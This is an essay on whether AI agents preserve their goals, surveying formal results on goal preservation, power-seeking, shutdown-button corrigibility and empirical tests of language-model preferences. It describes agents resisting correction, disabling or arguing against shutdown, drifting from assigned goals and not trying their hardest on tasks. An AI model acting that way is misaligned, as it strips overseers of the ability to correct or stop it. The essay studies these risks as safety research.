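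Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent modifies itself only in ways that keep its behavior optimal by its original utility function, at least in the situations that actually arise. It can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. An earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) covered agents that modify themselves only for a strict gain, and Everitt and colleagues' proof also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

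Whether an agent preserves its goal therefore depends on how it is designed. The realistic design is tempting because the other two can perform arbitrarily badly by the goal their designers gave them. But if the designers made a mistake in the original utility function, the realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it.

### A timetable of wants

An agent whose wants vary with context can still have a goal to protect. In one forum discussion, a participant claimed that agents don't tend to preserve utility functions that depend on time or context. Another replied that an agent that wants A at one time and B at another would still resist having its utility function replaced by one that favored something else at those times. The first participant then admitted to having mixed things up.

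Suppose a robot delivers ten parcels on Friday and cleans ten rooms a day on Saturday and Sunday. It has one lasting utility function, which gives a point for each parcel delivered on Friday and each room cleaned at the weekend, so its normal routine scores 30. If it accepted an offer to make it want to deliver parcels every day, it would score only 10 by its present function, because weekend parcels earn nothing. It therefore has a reason to refuse, in order to protect the whole timetable.

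Now suppose that the robot's function on Friday gives a point for each parcel on any day, and that a different function replaces it on Saturday. Friday's function gives the weekend of cleaning no value, so the normal routine scores 10. Blocking the replacement and continuing to deliver parcels would score 30, so the robot would give up as many as 20 parcels to do so.

So this robot also has something to protect, and it wants to stop the timetable that the other robot wants to keep. Both follow the same routine unless they get a chance to alter it. A changing function removes the incentive only under some further condition, such as the robot not foreseeing the change, caring only about the current day, or letting its later functions score the later days, as a hedonistic agent does.

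Machines that learn what people want show why this matters to designers. The philosopher Daniel Dewey proposed giving an agent several candidate utility functions and averaging them, with weights that depend on the evidence so far. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that this average,

u′(h) = Σ P(u | h)·u(h),

is itself a single function of the history that never changes. New evidence alters which actions score well, but an agent that protects u′ also protects the role that evidence plays in it. If learning instead replaces the agent's function with a new one, Everitt and colleagues expect a realistic agent to turn itself into one that no longer learns.

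### The case for contextual utility functions

A forum essay from early 2026 argues that AI systems probably have contextual utility functions U(x; c), and that this undermines the usual prediction that a misaligned superintelligence would wipe people out. The essay is partly a reply to Yudkowsky, who wrote that the danger doesn't depend on whether a superintelligence wants one thing or a hundred. The essayist agrees that the number of wants doesn't matter but thinks it matters whether they stay the same, since an agent whose wants change may undo what it did earlier.

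The essay begins by counting possible utility functions. With n outcomes, m contexts and k possible scores, there are kⁿ functions of the outcome alone and kⁿᵐ functions of outcome and context together. For three outcomes, two contexts and ten scores, that is 1,000 against 1,000,000, so only one contextual function in 1,000 ignores the context. Real systems have far more contexts, because a context can include everything the system observes and remembers, as well as the state of its hardware. Because training starts from random settings, the essayist expects the system's preferences to depend heavily on context at first.

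This count doesn't distinguish between the two robots, because U(x; c) can describe either of them. Even if nearly every AI system had context-dependent wants, we couldn't infer that few systems would protect those wants.

Counting the possible functions also doesn't show how likely training is to produce each one. Suppose a program trained to tell cats from dogs sees 20 new pictures. It could label them in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways, only one of which is entirely correct. If every labelling were equally likely, the program would get half the pictures right on average, but training routinely produces programs that do much better.

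In a separate argument about training, the essayist describes developers rewarding an agent for getting from A to D, where the best route passes through B and C. One agent wants D from the start and plans the route. Another wants B when it is at A, C when it is at B, and D when it is at C. Both walk A–B–C–D every time, so the reward doesn't favour either. In unfamiliar surroundings, the agent that wants D might keep looking for it, while the other might do almost anything.

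That is a good objection to inferring a constant goal from success in training, but the same behaviour is equally poor evidence that the agent wants only the next place. The essayist prefers the second explanation as simpler, since reacting to each place requires no model of the world. That is plausible for a single route with four stops. But on a grid of 100 squares, an agent that stores what to want next needs 99 entries for each destination, or 9,900 for all of them. An agent that can plan needs one map, a way to search it, and the destination. The more varied the training, the less obvious it is that separate local wants are the simpler solution.

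Varied training can also make the agents behave differently. If developers close the road from B to C, the agent that wants D will take the shortest detour to D, while the other may go round to C first. So whether training favours a lasting goal depends partly on how much the training tasks vary.

The essay concludes that a superintelligence pursuing some strange goal would move the world further and further from its training conditions, so its goals would keep changing and its efforts might largely cancel out. People might also be able to shift its values by changing its surroundings. These conclusions hold only if the agent doesn't foresee the changes or doesn't mind them. The essayist doubts that the agent would try to lock in the preferences it has in one context, partly because it might regard the pattern of change as part of its identity. But an agent that valued the pattern would have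 a lasting utility function and a reason to protect it.

### When selection rewards wanting the means

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, give a better reason to expect agents to want B and C for their own sake. Only descendants count in natural selection, yet people also want food, sex and many other things that are merely means to having them. Samuelson and Swinkels explain this as a correction for mistakes.

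In their model, an agent decides whether to take an option, such as eating some food. Let p be its chance of success (surviving long enough to reproduce, say) if it eats, and q its chance if it doesn't. It receives a signal about each chance and turns both signals into estimates by the same rule, because evolution can't supply a separate rule for every situation. Success has a utility of 1, and eating has a utility of y. If δ is the agent's estimate of p − q, it eats whenever δ + y > 0. The best value of y satisfies

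E[p − q | δ = −y] = 0.

When the agent can't decide, eating and not eating should be equally good for it on average. If it interprets its signals correctly, the best y is 0 and it needs to want only success.

In one of their examples, q is always 1/3, but the agent's signal about q is pure noise, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The agent observes p exactly, and p is also spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the agent takes both signals at face value, the average of p − q for a given δ is 1/6 + δ/2. This average is 0 when δ = −1/3, so the best y is 1/3. An agent that wants only success succeeds 50 per cent of the time, and one that also likes eating for its own sake succeeds about 52.5 per cent of the time.

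Selection can also favour preferences that depend on the menu of available options. An agent may know a lot about the dangers of a particular hunt but little about whether a famine is coming, so it should trust its judgement more about going hunting than about leaving food uneaten. Making steak more attractive everywhere would send the agent on too many dangerous hunts, whereas making it unpleasant to leave a visible steak uneaten would affect only the choice in which its judgement is worse. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the best utility function has no such menu-dependence if and only if a single value for steak corrects the agent's mistakes in both situations.

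This supports the essayist's claim that selecting for performance can produce context-dependent wants. But the agent in the model still wants success, and it likes food in addition to that. It also has no need for this added want when it processes information correctly, so we should expect such wants to be strongest in systems that understand their situation poorly. Training a neural network may not impose the same limits as evolution, since it can adjust both how a system interprets evidence and what it wants.

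An agent that comes to want the means to its goal as an end in itself isn't necessarily safer. If the means is money, the agent may keep collecting it after it has enough for the original goal.

### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Omohundro gave power little explicit role in his paper, as *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes, but later researchers have treated power as something agents with many different goals would seek. Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021). They showed that in Markov decision processes, where the next state depends only on the current state and action, certain symmetries in the environment are enough for optimal policies to tend to seek power over it. Alex Turner then worked out how such results depend on what the utility function can assign value to.

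His example is an agent that looks at a black-and-white picture and flips one pixel at every step. If it flips pixel 1 at the first step, it "dies", and nothing it does later affects the picture. In a small version with four pixels and four steps, flipping pixel 2 first leaves the agent three free choices among four pixels, which lead to 4³ = 64 different sequences of pictures, while flipping pixel 1 first leads to only one.

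Suppose a utility function gives each sequence of pictures a score, and we reassign those scores among the sequences in every possible way. If no two scores are equal, the dead sequence has the highest score of these 65 sequences in only 1/65 of the reassignments. So flipping pixel 2 is at least as good as flipping pixel 1 in at least 64/65 of them.

The tendency to favour survival disappears if utility also depends on the agent's actions. A dead agent can still choose among four actions at each step, though they have no effect, so there are 64 possible histories after either first move. Equal numbers of reassignments therefore favour dying and surviving. Turner says optimal behaviour for such functions will usually look like random twitching, which recalls Shah's robot.

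For comparison, suppose the agent gets a reward for each picture, stays on the final picture forever, and maximises its average reward. Then only the final picture matters.

| What utility can score | Possibilities if the agent survives | Possibilities if it dies | Share of reassignments for which surviving is at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final picture | 8 | 1 | At least 8/9 |
| The sequence of pictures | 64 | 1 | At least 64/65 |
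| The sequence of pictures and actions | 64 | 64 | No tendency either way |

(Turner counts all 16 patterns of four pixels as possible final pictures, but an agent that has to flip a pixel at every step can reach only half of them.)

Letting utility depend on the past doesn't by itself weaken the prediction that agents will avoid shutdown. A utility function that scores everything the agent sees gives it a stronger tendency to survive than one that scores only what it sees at the end. The tendency disappears when utility can depend on actions that make no difference to what the agent sees. The prediction for a context-dependent function therefore depends heavily on whether the context consists of events in the world or the agent's own actions.

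A commenter on Turner's results described chess programs that assigned every position a random value. Programs that searched further ahead still beat those that searched less deeply. Having more available moves leads to more possible positions, one of which is likely to have a very high value, so the deeper-searching programs tended to choose moves that preserved their mobility.

These results have the same weakness as the essay's argument. They count how many reassignments of a utility function favour survival, but don't measure how likely training is to produce any of them. People also choose goals with some structure instead of drawing them at random. The danger from power-seeking depends on the environment too. *A world in which the alignment problem seems lower-stakes* describes a universe in two halves, with a person in one and an AI in the other, to show that this danger isn't intrinsic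 to the alignment problem.

In 2023 Turner added a note saying his pixel result was correct in its narrow technical claims but practically irrelevant to alignment. His reasons were that trained systems don't follow optimal policies, and that using rewards to adjust a network doesn't make those rewards its goals. A follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli doesn't assume optimality. It shows that a decision procedure tends to seek power if it is retargetable, which roughly means that changing its settings can redirect it towards other outcomes.

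Suppose that the agent in the pixel example gets a new random goal every day, and that each goal has an 8/9 chance of favouring survival. On any given day the agent will probably resist shutdown. But the chance that it resists for 30 days in a row is (8/9)³⁰, or about 3 per cent, so it will probably switch itself off within a month. This is the essayist's strongest argument, because the agent only has to want to stop on one day. However, it could do something terrible before that day comes, and an agent with foresight could use the first day to stop its goal from changing.

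### Goals with an off switch

Designers could also use context by making the agent's utility depend on whether someone has pressed a shutdown button. If pressing the button replaced the agent's goal with a goal of shutting down, an agent that foresaw this would, like the Friday robot, have a reason to keep people away from the button. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues considered a single utility function that scores the agent on its work if nobody presses the button and on shutting down if somebody does.

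The scores for finishing a task and for shutting down on request are hard to balance. Suppose finishing is worth 10, shutting down on request is worth 1, the chance of a request is 50 per cent, and disabling or pressing the button lowers the agent's score by 1. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, so the agent would disable the button and get 10 − 1 = 9. If shutting down on request were worth 20, leaving the button alone would be worth 15, so the agent would press the button itself and get 20 − 1 = 19.

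One remedy is to add compensation, so that the agent expects 10 either way. It then has no reason to disable the button or press it, but it also has no reason to keep the button working. If the button broke and repairing it lowered the agent's utility by 0.1, the agent would leave it broken. Soares and colleagues didn't find a version that met all their requirements.

Thornley has since proved more general results about the difficulty. An agent that discriminates well enough between outcomes to be useful will often prefer that the shutdown button be pressed or that it stay unpressed, and will try to bring about the outcome it prefers. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove a related result, assuming that preferences about shutdown are independent of preferences about the task. Utility is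 then the sum of a score for the task and a score for the response to the shutdown instruction.

Suppose an agent gets value t from continuing its task and extra value s from shutting down. It needs s > t to obey "shut down" and t > s to obey "carry on", so no fixed s works for both. If s depends on the instruction, it can be above t after "shut down" and below t after "carry on". Benavoli and colleagues conclude that an agent can be both useful and willing to shut down only if its preference about shutdown depends on context in this way.

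A finite bonus for obeying still isn't enough for every task, since a bonus of 100 wouldn't stop an agent whose task was worth 150. Benavoli and colleagues therefore have the agent compare options first by how well they respect the shutdown instruction, and consider the task only to break ties. This violates continuity, as does the robot's rule of considering speed only when two risks of injury are equal.

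Absolute priority has its own drawbacks. If checking the button once more always made the agent slightly less likely to miss an instruction, the agent would never start work. And if the agent can influence which instruction it gets, and obeying either one scores the same, the task breaks the tie, which gives the agent a reason to talk its user out of shutting it down.

Thornley's own proposal drops completeness instead. Suppose a factory robot will stop either at noon or at five, depending on whether someone presses the button. For a given stopping time, it prefers to make more parts, but it has no preference between any output by noon and any output by five. If it leaves the button alone, it makes 30 parts by noon or 80 by five, depending on when it stops. If disabling the button means making one part fewer, the totals are 29 and 79.

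Thornley adds a rule that the robot prefers an option that is better for at least one stopping time and worse for none. Leaving the button alone is better for both stopping times, so the robot doesn't disable it, even though disabling it would make a longer day more likely. The robot is still useful because it tries to make as many parts as it can before it stops.

The robot's lack of preference has to be a gap, like the collector's between the egg and the album, not indifference. If the robot were indifferent between making 30 parts by noon and 80 by five, the chance to make 31 by noon would give it a reason to cause the earlier shutdown. If it has a gap instead, one extra part doesn't make it prefer the earlier shutdown.

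This proposal needs preferences that are stable but incomplete, so it depends on whether capable agents can keep their preferences incomplete. Petersen's results suggest they can, without accepting sure losses. The rule also gives the robot a reason to leave the button alone only if disabling it means giving something up, though it nearly always will. Training such preferences is a harder problem. Benavoli and colleagues point out that developers usually ask people to choose the better of two answers and don't let them say that the answers are incomparable. Someone who can't rank two answers may choose differently each time, and a system designed for complete preferences will treat this inconsistency as a mistake.

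## How far the measured preferences of language models depend on context

Predictions about how an AI system would treat its goals assume that it has goals of a certain kind. Researchers have begun to test this on language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In these tests, saying that a model prefers x to y means only that it tends to pick x when someone asks it to choose. Four properties matter to the coherence argument:

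1. Transitivity within one context: the model's choices in a single setting fit one ranking.
2. Stability across contexts: the ranking stays the same when the setting changes.
3. Persistence over a task: the model pursues the same goal from the first step to the last.
4. Influence on behaviour: the ranking affects what the model does when nobody is asking it to choose between outcomes.

A model can have some of these properties without the others. The voucher holder's ranking of tea and coffee is transitive in the morning and in the evening, but it isn't stable. Someone can have a stable ranking of charities without ever giving money to one.

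### From choices to utilities

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method that much of the later work uses or tests. The researchers gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and receiving a kayak. The model had to choose the outcome it would prefer by answering only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and they presented the outcomes in both orders in case the model favoured one of the letters.

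A model's answers to the same question can vary, so the method gives each outcome x a range of utilities, with a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). It treats each choice as if the model drew one utility for each outcome from a bell curve and picked the higher. This is called a Thurstonian model, and it implies that

P(x ≻ y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)]),

where Φ turns a number into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 50 per cent and Φ(1) is about 84 per cent. If the kayak has a mean of 1, $10 has a mean of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the language model should pick the kayak about 84 per cent of the time. A computer adjusts the means and variances until the predicted percentages are as close as possible to the observed ones. Researchers can then test the fit on pairs that they left out.

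In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, choices between lotteries determine the size of a difference in utility. Mazeika and colleagues instead infer it from how reliably a model picks one outcome over another, so a large difference might reflect an easy comparison more than a strong preference. For example, always picking $11 over $10 doesn't show a strong preference for the extra dollar. They therefore also asked the models about lotteries. In more capable models, the fitted utility of a lottery was closer to the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities.

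Forcing the model to answer can also hide missing preferences. When GPT-4o had no firm preference, it often answered "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Averaging over the two orders gives each outcome a 50 per cent chance, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as indifference. But a preferential gap, like the collector's between the egg and the album, could produce the same answers. Adding a dollar to one option, as in the collector's case, would help to distinguish a gap from indifference. Mazeika and colleagues infer that preferences become more complete because larger models choose more decisively, but that doesn't settle whether the cases where models remain indecisive are gaps.

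### Transitivity within one context

Mazeika and colleagues looked for preference cycles by sampling sets of three outcomes. Cycles became rarer as models became more capable, and their probability fell below 1 per cent in the largest models. A single set of utilities also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones.

We would expect this trend from the coherence argument, but pressure to avoid exploitation may not be the cause. The larger models also had more similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues suggest is because the models trained on overlapping text. A model could acquire a transitive ranking by learning what most writers think about kayaks, poverty and asteroid impacts, without anyone ever having exploited cycles in its preferences.

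Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that one noisy ranking is not enough to predict a model's preferences. They tested seven models with public weights on four sets of 50 items. The models had to choose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger of two American cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life.

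Their test uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model picks A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 60 per cent of the time, the condition requires it to pick A over C at least 70 per cent of the time. The models violated this condition more often than they would if their choices came from a single ranking with random noise, even when the wording of the question and the order of the options stayed the same.

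Chawla and colleagues propose that a model mixes several rankings, each of them transitive. Suppose it uses one of these three rankings at random each time it answers:

- A ≻ B ≻ C
- B ≻ C ≻ A
- C ≻ A ≻ B

Suppose a model uses three rankings, each a third of the time: A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. It will then pick A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each. The majority choices form a cycle although no single ranking does, as can also happen when people vote. Allowing up to five rankings often improved predictions of choices that the researchers had left out, especially for the car dilemmas and the half-lives. But some models needed only one ranking, including Gemma 4 31B in every domain except jokes.

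The violations alone don't refute the kind of utility that Mazeika and colleagues fitted. Strong stochastic transitivity follows if the noise has the same distribution for every outcome, but their method allows some outcomes to be noisier than others. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, with variances of 0.125, 0.125 and 3.875. Their formula then predicts that the language model will pick A over B 84 per cent of the time, B over C 60 per cent, and A over C only 69 per cent. These choices violate strong stochastic transitivity, although the mean utilities always rank A first, B second and C third.

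Cycles in the majority choices are stronger evidence, because the Thurstonian formula can't produce them. In choosing whom to sacrifice, for instance, GPT-OSS 20B tended to pick a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. But Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise affecting several items together could look like a mixture of rankings.

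A mixture of rankings doesn't have to reflect a mixture of values. It took several rankings to describe how DeepSeek-R1 14B compared city populations, and Denver came third in two of them and 41st in the most common one, which looks like confusion about Denver. For the car dilemmas, Chawla and colleagues interpret some of the rankings as different moral outlooks, but they haven't checked this against the models' reasoning or internal workings.

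A model's answers can also be transitive on one type of question and inconsistent on another. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a traveller's or tenant's tastes and asked two kinds of question about that person: the most they would pay for an item, and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it and another offer equally good.

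Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $300 for flight A, which costs $250, and up to $400 for flight B, which costs $320. Flight A is then worth $50 more than its price and flight B $80 more, so a $30 rise in B's price would make the traveller indifferent between them. Suppose the model is then asked what change in B's price would make the traveller indifferent. If it answers that the price must fall by $10, no single set of dollar values fits both answers.

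All six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, failed this test overall. The two methods gave significantly different results in 42 to 88 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model, and clearly favoured opposite offers in 2 to 13 per cent. The average error of the best-fitting values was at most about 6 per cent of the price for flights and apartments but 19 to 45 per cent for hotels.

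This is a serious problem for anyone who builds a shopping assistant from such answers. It is weaker evidence about the models' own preferences, because the models were estimating someone else's. What people say they would pay also depends on how the question is asked, and Ford and colleagues didn't test people on the same items.

### Stability across contexts

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the way a question was presented affected the utilities they fitted for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into other languages, reworded them, introduced typing errors, and replaced the option labels "A" and "B" with others. They also placed the questions after long passages of software engineering work. The fitted utilities remained highly correlated across all these changes.

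None of these changes gave the model a different reason for choosing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) changed the task surrounding the choice. The model either answered the bare question or made the choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. It could reason at some length before answering. Five models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, made more than 1.2 million choices in all.

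The first experiment compared 15 countries on six traits. Four traits were matters of taste, such as which country has better "vibes". The other two, which country is more democratic and which has the higher life expectancy, had factual or nearly factual answers. With five models, six traits and 10 possible pairs of the five contexts, there were 300 comparisons between contexts. The models' choices differed significantly in 37 per cent of them.

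Trhlik and colleagues then repeated the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B, changing either the wording or the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

| What changed | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Wording of the question | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |
| The writing task | 22 of 60 (37%) |

At a 5 per cent significance level, a test should flag about 5 per cent of comparisons even if nothing has changed. The temperature result is therefore what we would expect from chance, and the wording result is not far above that. The effect of the task is much too large to be due to chance.

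Every model favoured countries in the Global South more when writing the video script, and countries in the Global North more when answering the bare question, than it did on average over the five contexts. Researchers who use only the bare question will therefore tend to find more bias towards the North than they would in other contexts.

The second experiment fitted utilities to 50 outcomes involving human lives, money, animals, world events, AI systems gaining resources, and the model's own shutdown or modification. The broad ordering was similar across contexts: the rankings from any two had an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 means identical. However, 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Both findings can hold because small moves in a long list barely affect the correlation. If 48 of the 50 outcomes each moved four places, it could still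 be 0.96.

Rankings of world events, such as nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease, changed least. Rankings of animals and of human lives changed much more. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other three contexts.

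The sizes of the utilities also varied. Mazeika and colleagues had used fitted utilities to calculate exchange rates and reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Trhlik and colleagues calculated a simpler rate in each context by setting the utility of "no change" to 0 and dividing one outcome's utility by another's. If saving some elephants scored 2 and a sum of money scored 4 in one context, but they scored 3 and 2.5 in another, the rate would rise from 0.5 to 1.2, a factor of 2.4. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate in the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest.

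That figure compares the two most extreme contexts for each pair. Averaged over all pairs of contexts, the typical shift was a factor of about 1.55. The largest shifts are hard to interpret, since a small change in a utility close to 0 can change a ratio a lot. But even the typical shift makes a statement like "ten American lives for one Japanese life" incomplete unless it specifies the context.

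### Choosing for a Reddit post

A model writing a Reddit post may choose what suits the post, just as a speechwriter can give two candidates different opinions without changing her own. Trhlik and colleagues avoided telling the models to play a character. But the video script has to be in the first person, with the user as the speaker, so the model's choices for it at least partly reflect what it expects that user to think.

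The measurements do not show whether context changes the models' preferences or only their guesses about what users expect. In either case, a newspaper that wants to know which countries a model will praise in its articles should test it on articles. But the distinction matters for predicting what the model would do for its own purposes, because an agent that adapts its words to its readers might still have one lasting goal.

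Some of the effect probably doesn't reflect preferences. Context shifted choices in 31 per cent of comparisons on the two more factual traits, against 40 per cent on matters of taste. A model that changes its answer about life expectancy when it writes for Reddit may be reasoning less carefully, or imitating people who do, but its preferences haven't changed.

We could also restore a single ranking by treating praise for Kenya in a Reddit post and praise for Kenya in an essay as different outcomes, as we did with the dinner guest's last apple. Researchers could test whether this is more than a relabelling by asking the model in one context about a choice that will take effect in another, like the shopper buying Saturday's fruit on Friday. They could also separate the two questions that the Reddit task combines. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares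 models' film preferences, does this by using several wordings that ask for an evaluation and one that asks what suits an audience. The audience wording is expected to produce a different ranking.

Mazeika and colleagues asked models about changes in their own preferences. They took pairs of outcomes that a model had ranked, described a future in which its preference between them had reversed, and had the model compare that future with other outcomes. Larger models tended to dislike a reversal more when the existing preference was stronger. The realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' theory also judges changes to its goals by its present utility function.

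The models were answering questions about imaginary futures, and Mazeika and colleagues don't claim that current models actively resist changes to their values. If a model's ranking depends on what it is writing, it is unclear which ranking it would protect. The early-2026 forum essay was right to expect preferences to depend on context, but these experiments don't test its claim that such preferences would make a superintelligence less dangerous.

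### Persistence over a task

A model may also lose track of a goal while it works. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inherited Goal Drift* with a simulated investment fund. The model's goal, set in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), was to maximise profit. It then received news and stakeholder messages pressing it to reduce emissions instead, which it could do only by giving up profit. If the model invests its whole budget, the researchers measure drift as the share that goes to low-emission companies, so $20 of every $100 counts as 0.2.

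The older GPT-4o-mini drifted under this pressure, but the newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed almost no drift over 30 steps. Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over after GPT-4o-mini had drifted. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Versions of Claude and Gemini that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered.

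Some of this drift looks more like poor execution than a change of goal. In another test, the models had to minimise emissions for a time and then pursue profit instead. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini, many put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the green stocks they already held. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions required the model to use the entire budget.

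Models can also fail by sticking with a goal too long. When the researchers replaced the profit goal in the system prompt with an emissions goal after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. In both kinds of test, some models seem to have continued the pattern in the history they were given, whether or not it matched their instructions. Because the developer assigned the goals, these experiments tested whether models keep to an assigned goal, not whether they have lasting goals of their own.

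Models can fail more erratically on longer tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that work for long periods, describes results from Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it had a "meltdown" and rarely recovered. The meltdowns weren't clearly linked to how full the model's working memory was, so a lack of space doesn't seem to explain them.

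Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a preprint from Anthropic and its fellows programme, measured how much of a model's error is consistent. They ran each task many times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of the error that recurs in every run, and variance is the part that differs between runs. Incoherence here means variance divided by total error. Suppose two coding agents each pass, on average, 90 per cent of a task's ten tests. The first always fails the same test, so all its error is bias and its incoherence is 0. The second has a 10 per cent chance of failing each test. Its error on each test is 0.1, of which 0.1² = 0.01 is bias and 0.09 is variance, so its incoherence is 0.9.

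Hägele and colleagues applied this measure to models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were, even when they compared long and short attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Larger models still made fewer errors overall.

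They conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That is plausible for tasks like these, but variance between runs doesn't show that the model lacks a goal within each run. If a model picked one of two goals at random in each run and pursued it competently to the end, this measure would count much of the resulting error as incoherence. Chawla and colleagues' mixture of rankings could have the same effect. Incoherence is also measured as a share of total error, so it can rise while both kinds of error fall.

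### Influence on behaviour

A ranking that predicts a model's answers may have no effect on the model's other behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues took a first step beyond forced choices by asking open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. But the model is still answering a question about which outcome it would choose.

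Other researchers compare stated values with choices in realistic dilemmas. In one protocol described in *Mind the Gap* (2026), a model first picks the more important value from every pair in a list of 16 abstract values. It then chooses between actions in 3,000 dilemmas, and each choice counts as a win for the values that support the chosen action and a loss for those that support the other. Each stage produces a ranking of the values. The second ranking is harder to interpret because an action that supports two values counts as a win for both, even if only one affected the choice.

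Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first fitted utilities for seven models over outcomes such as saving the lives of people of a given religion or nationality. These utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting, so by the usual standard the models had coherent preferences.

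Each model then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations, supposedly for a competition. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of three language models compared the two pieces of work without being told which version each came from. Zhou and Ackerman also tried other changes to the prompt.

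| Version of the prompt | Compared with | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Offers a preferred outcome | Offers a less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do its best | Doesn't urge it | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Offers a harmful outcome | Mentions no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The second shows that the models could produce work that the judges rated more highly. Models told to do their best wrote more, so the judges may partly have been rewarding length, but these models' work also scored better on features such as the fluency of the translations.

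The models evidently weren't doing their best, even when promised a good outcome. In the comparison that tested the instruction to try harder, both prompts promised money for a children's hospital, and the instruction still improved the work. This counts against one possible defence of fitted utilities, that most of the outcomes on offer were good. On that defence, an expected utility maximiser with no preference for avoiding effort would do its best to save lives of any nationality, so the two versions should be equally good.

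The models may also have given little weight to a fictional sponsor. They didn't ignore the sponsor entirely, because their work got worse when it offered to fund something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman chose these harmful causes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, so this effect may come from that training and not from the fitted ranking.

The ranking might still influence other kinds of behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman describe a related 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Advising someone where to donate is close to choosing between outcomes, whereas writing a better essay to bring about an outcome requires the model to treat the essay as a means to that outcome. Omohundro's argument about power depends on this ability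 to treat actions as means. A chess robot that said it preferred winning but never acted in order to win would have no reason to stop anyone from unplugging it.
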